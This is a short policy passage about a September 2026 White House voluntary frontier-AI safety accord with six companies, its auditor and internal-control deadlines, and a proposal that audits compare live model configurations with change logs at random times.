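The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but meant to be "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It includes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal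 controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

Those standards may determine whether auditors examine prompts and thresholds. If they cover only how a company trains and tests a new model, an auditor could approve the company's controls without examining any overrides. A requirement to compare the live configuration with the change log at random times would fix much of this problem, and a company that already computes its configuration versions could meet it with little extra work.
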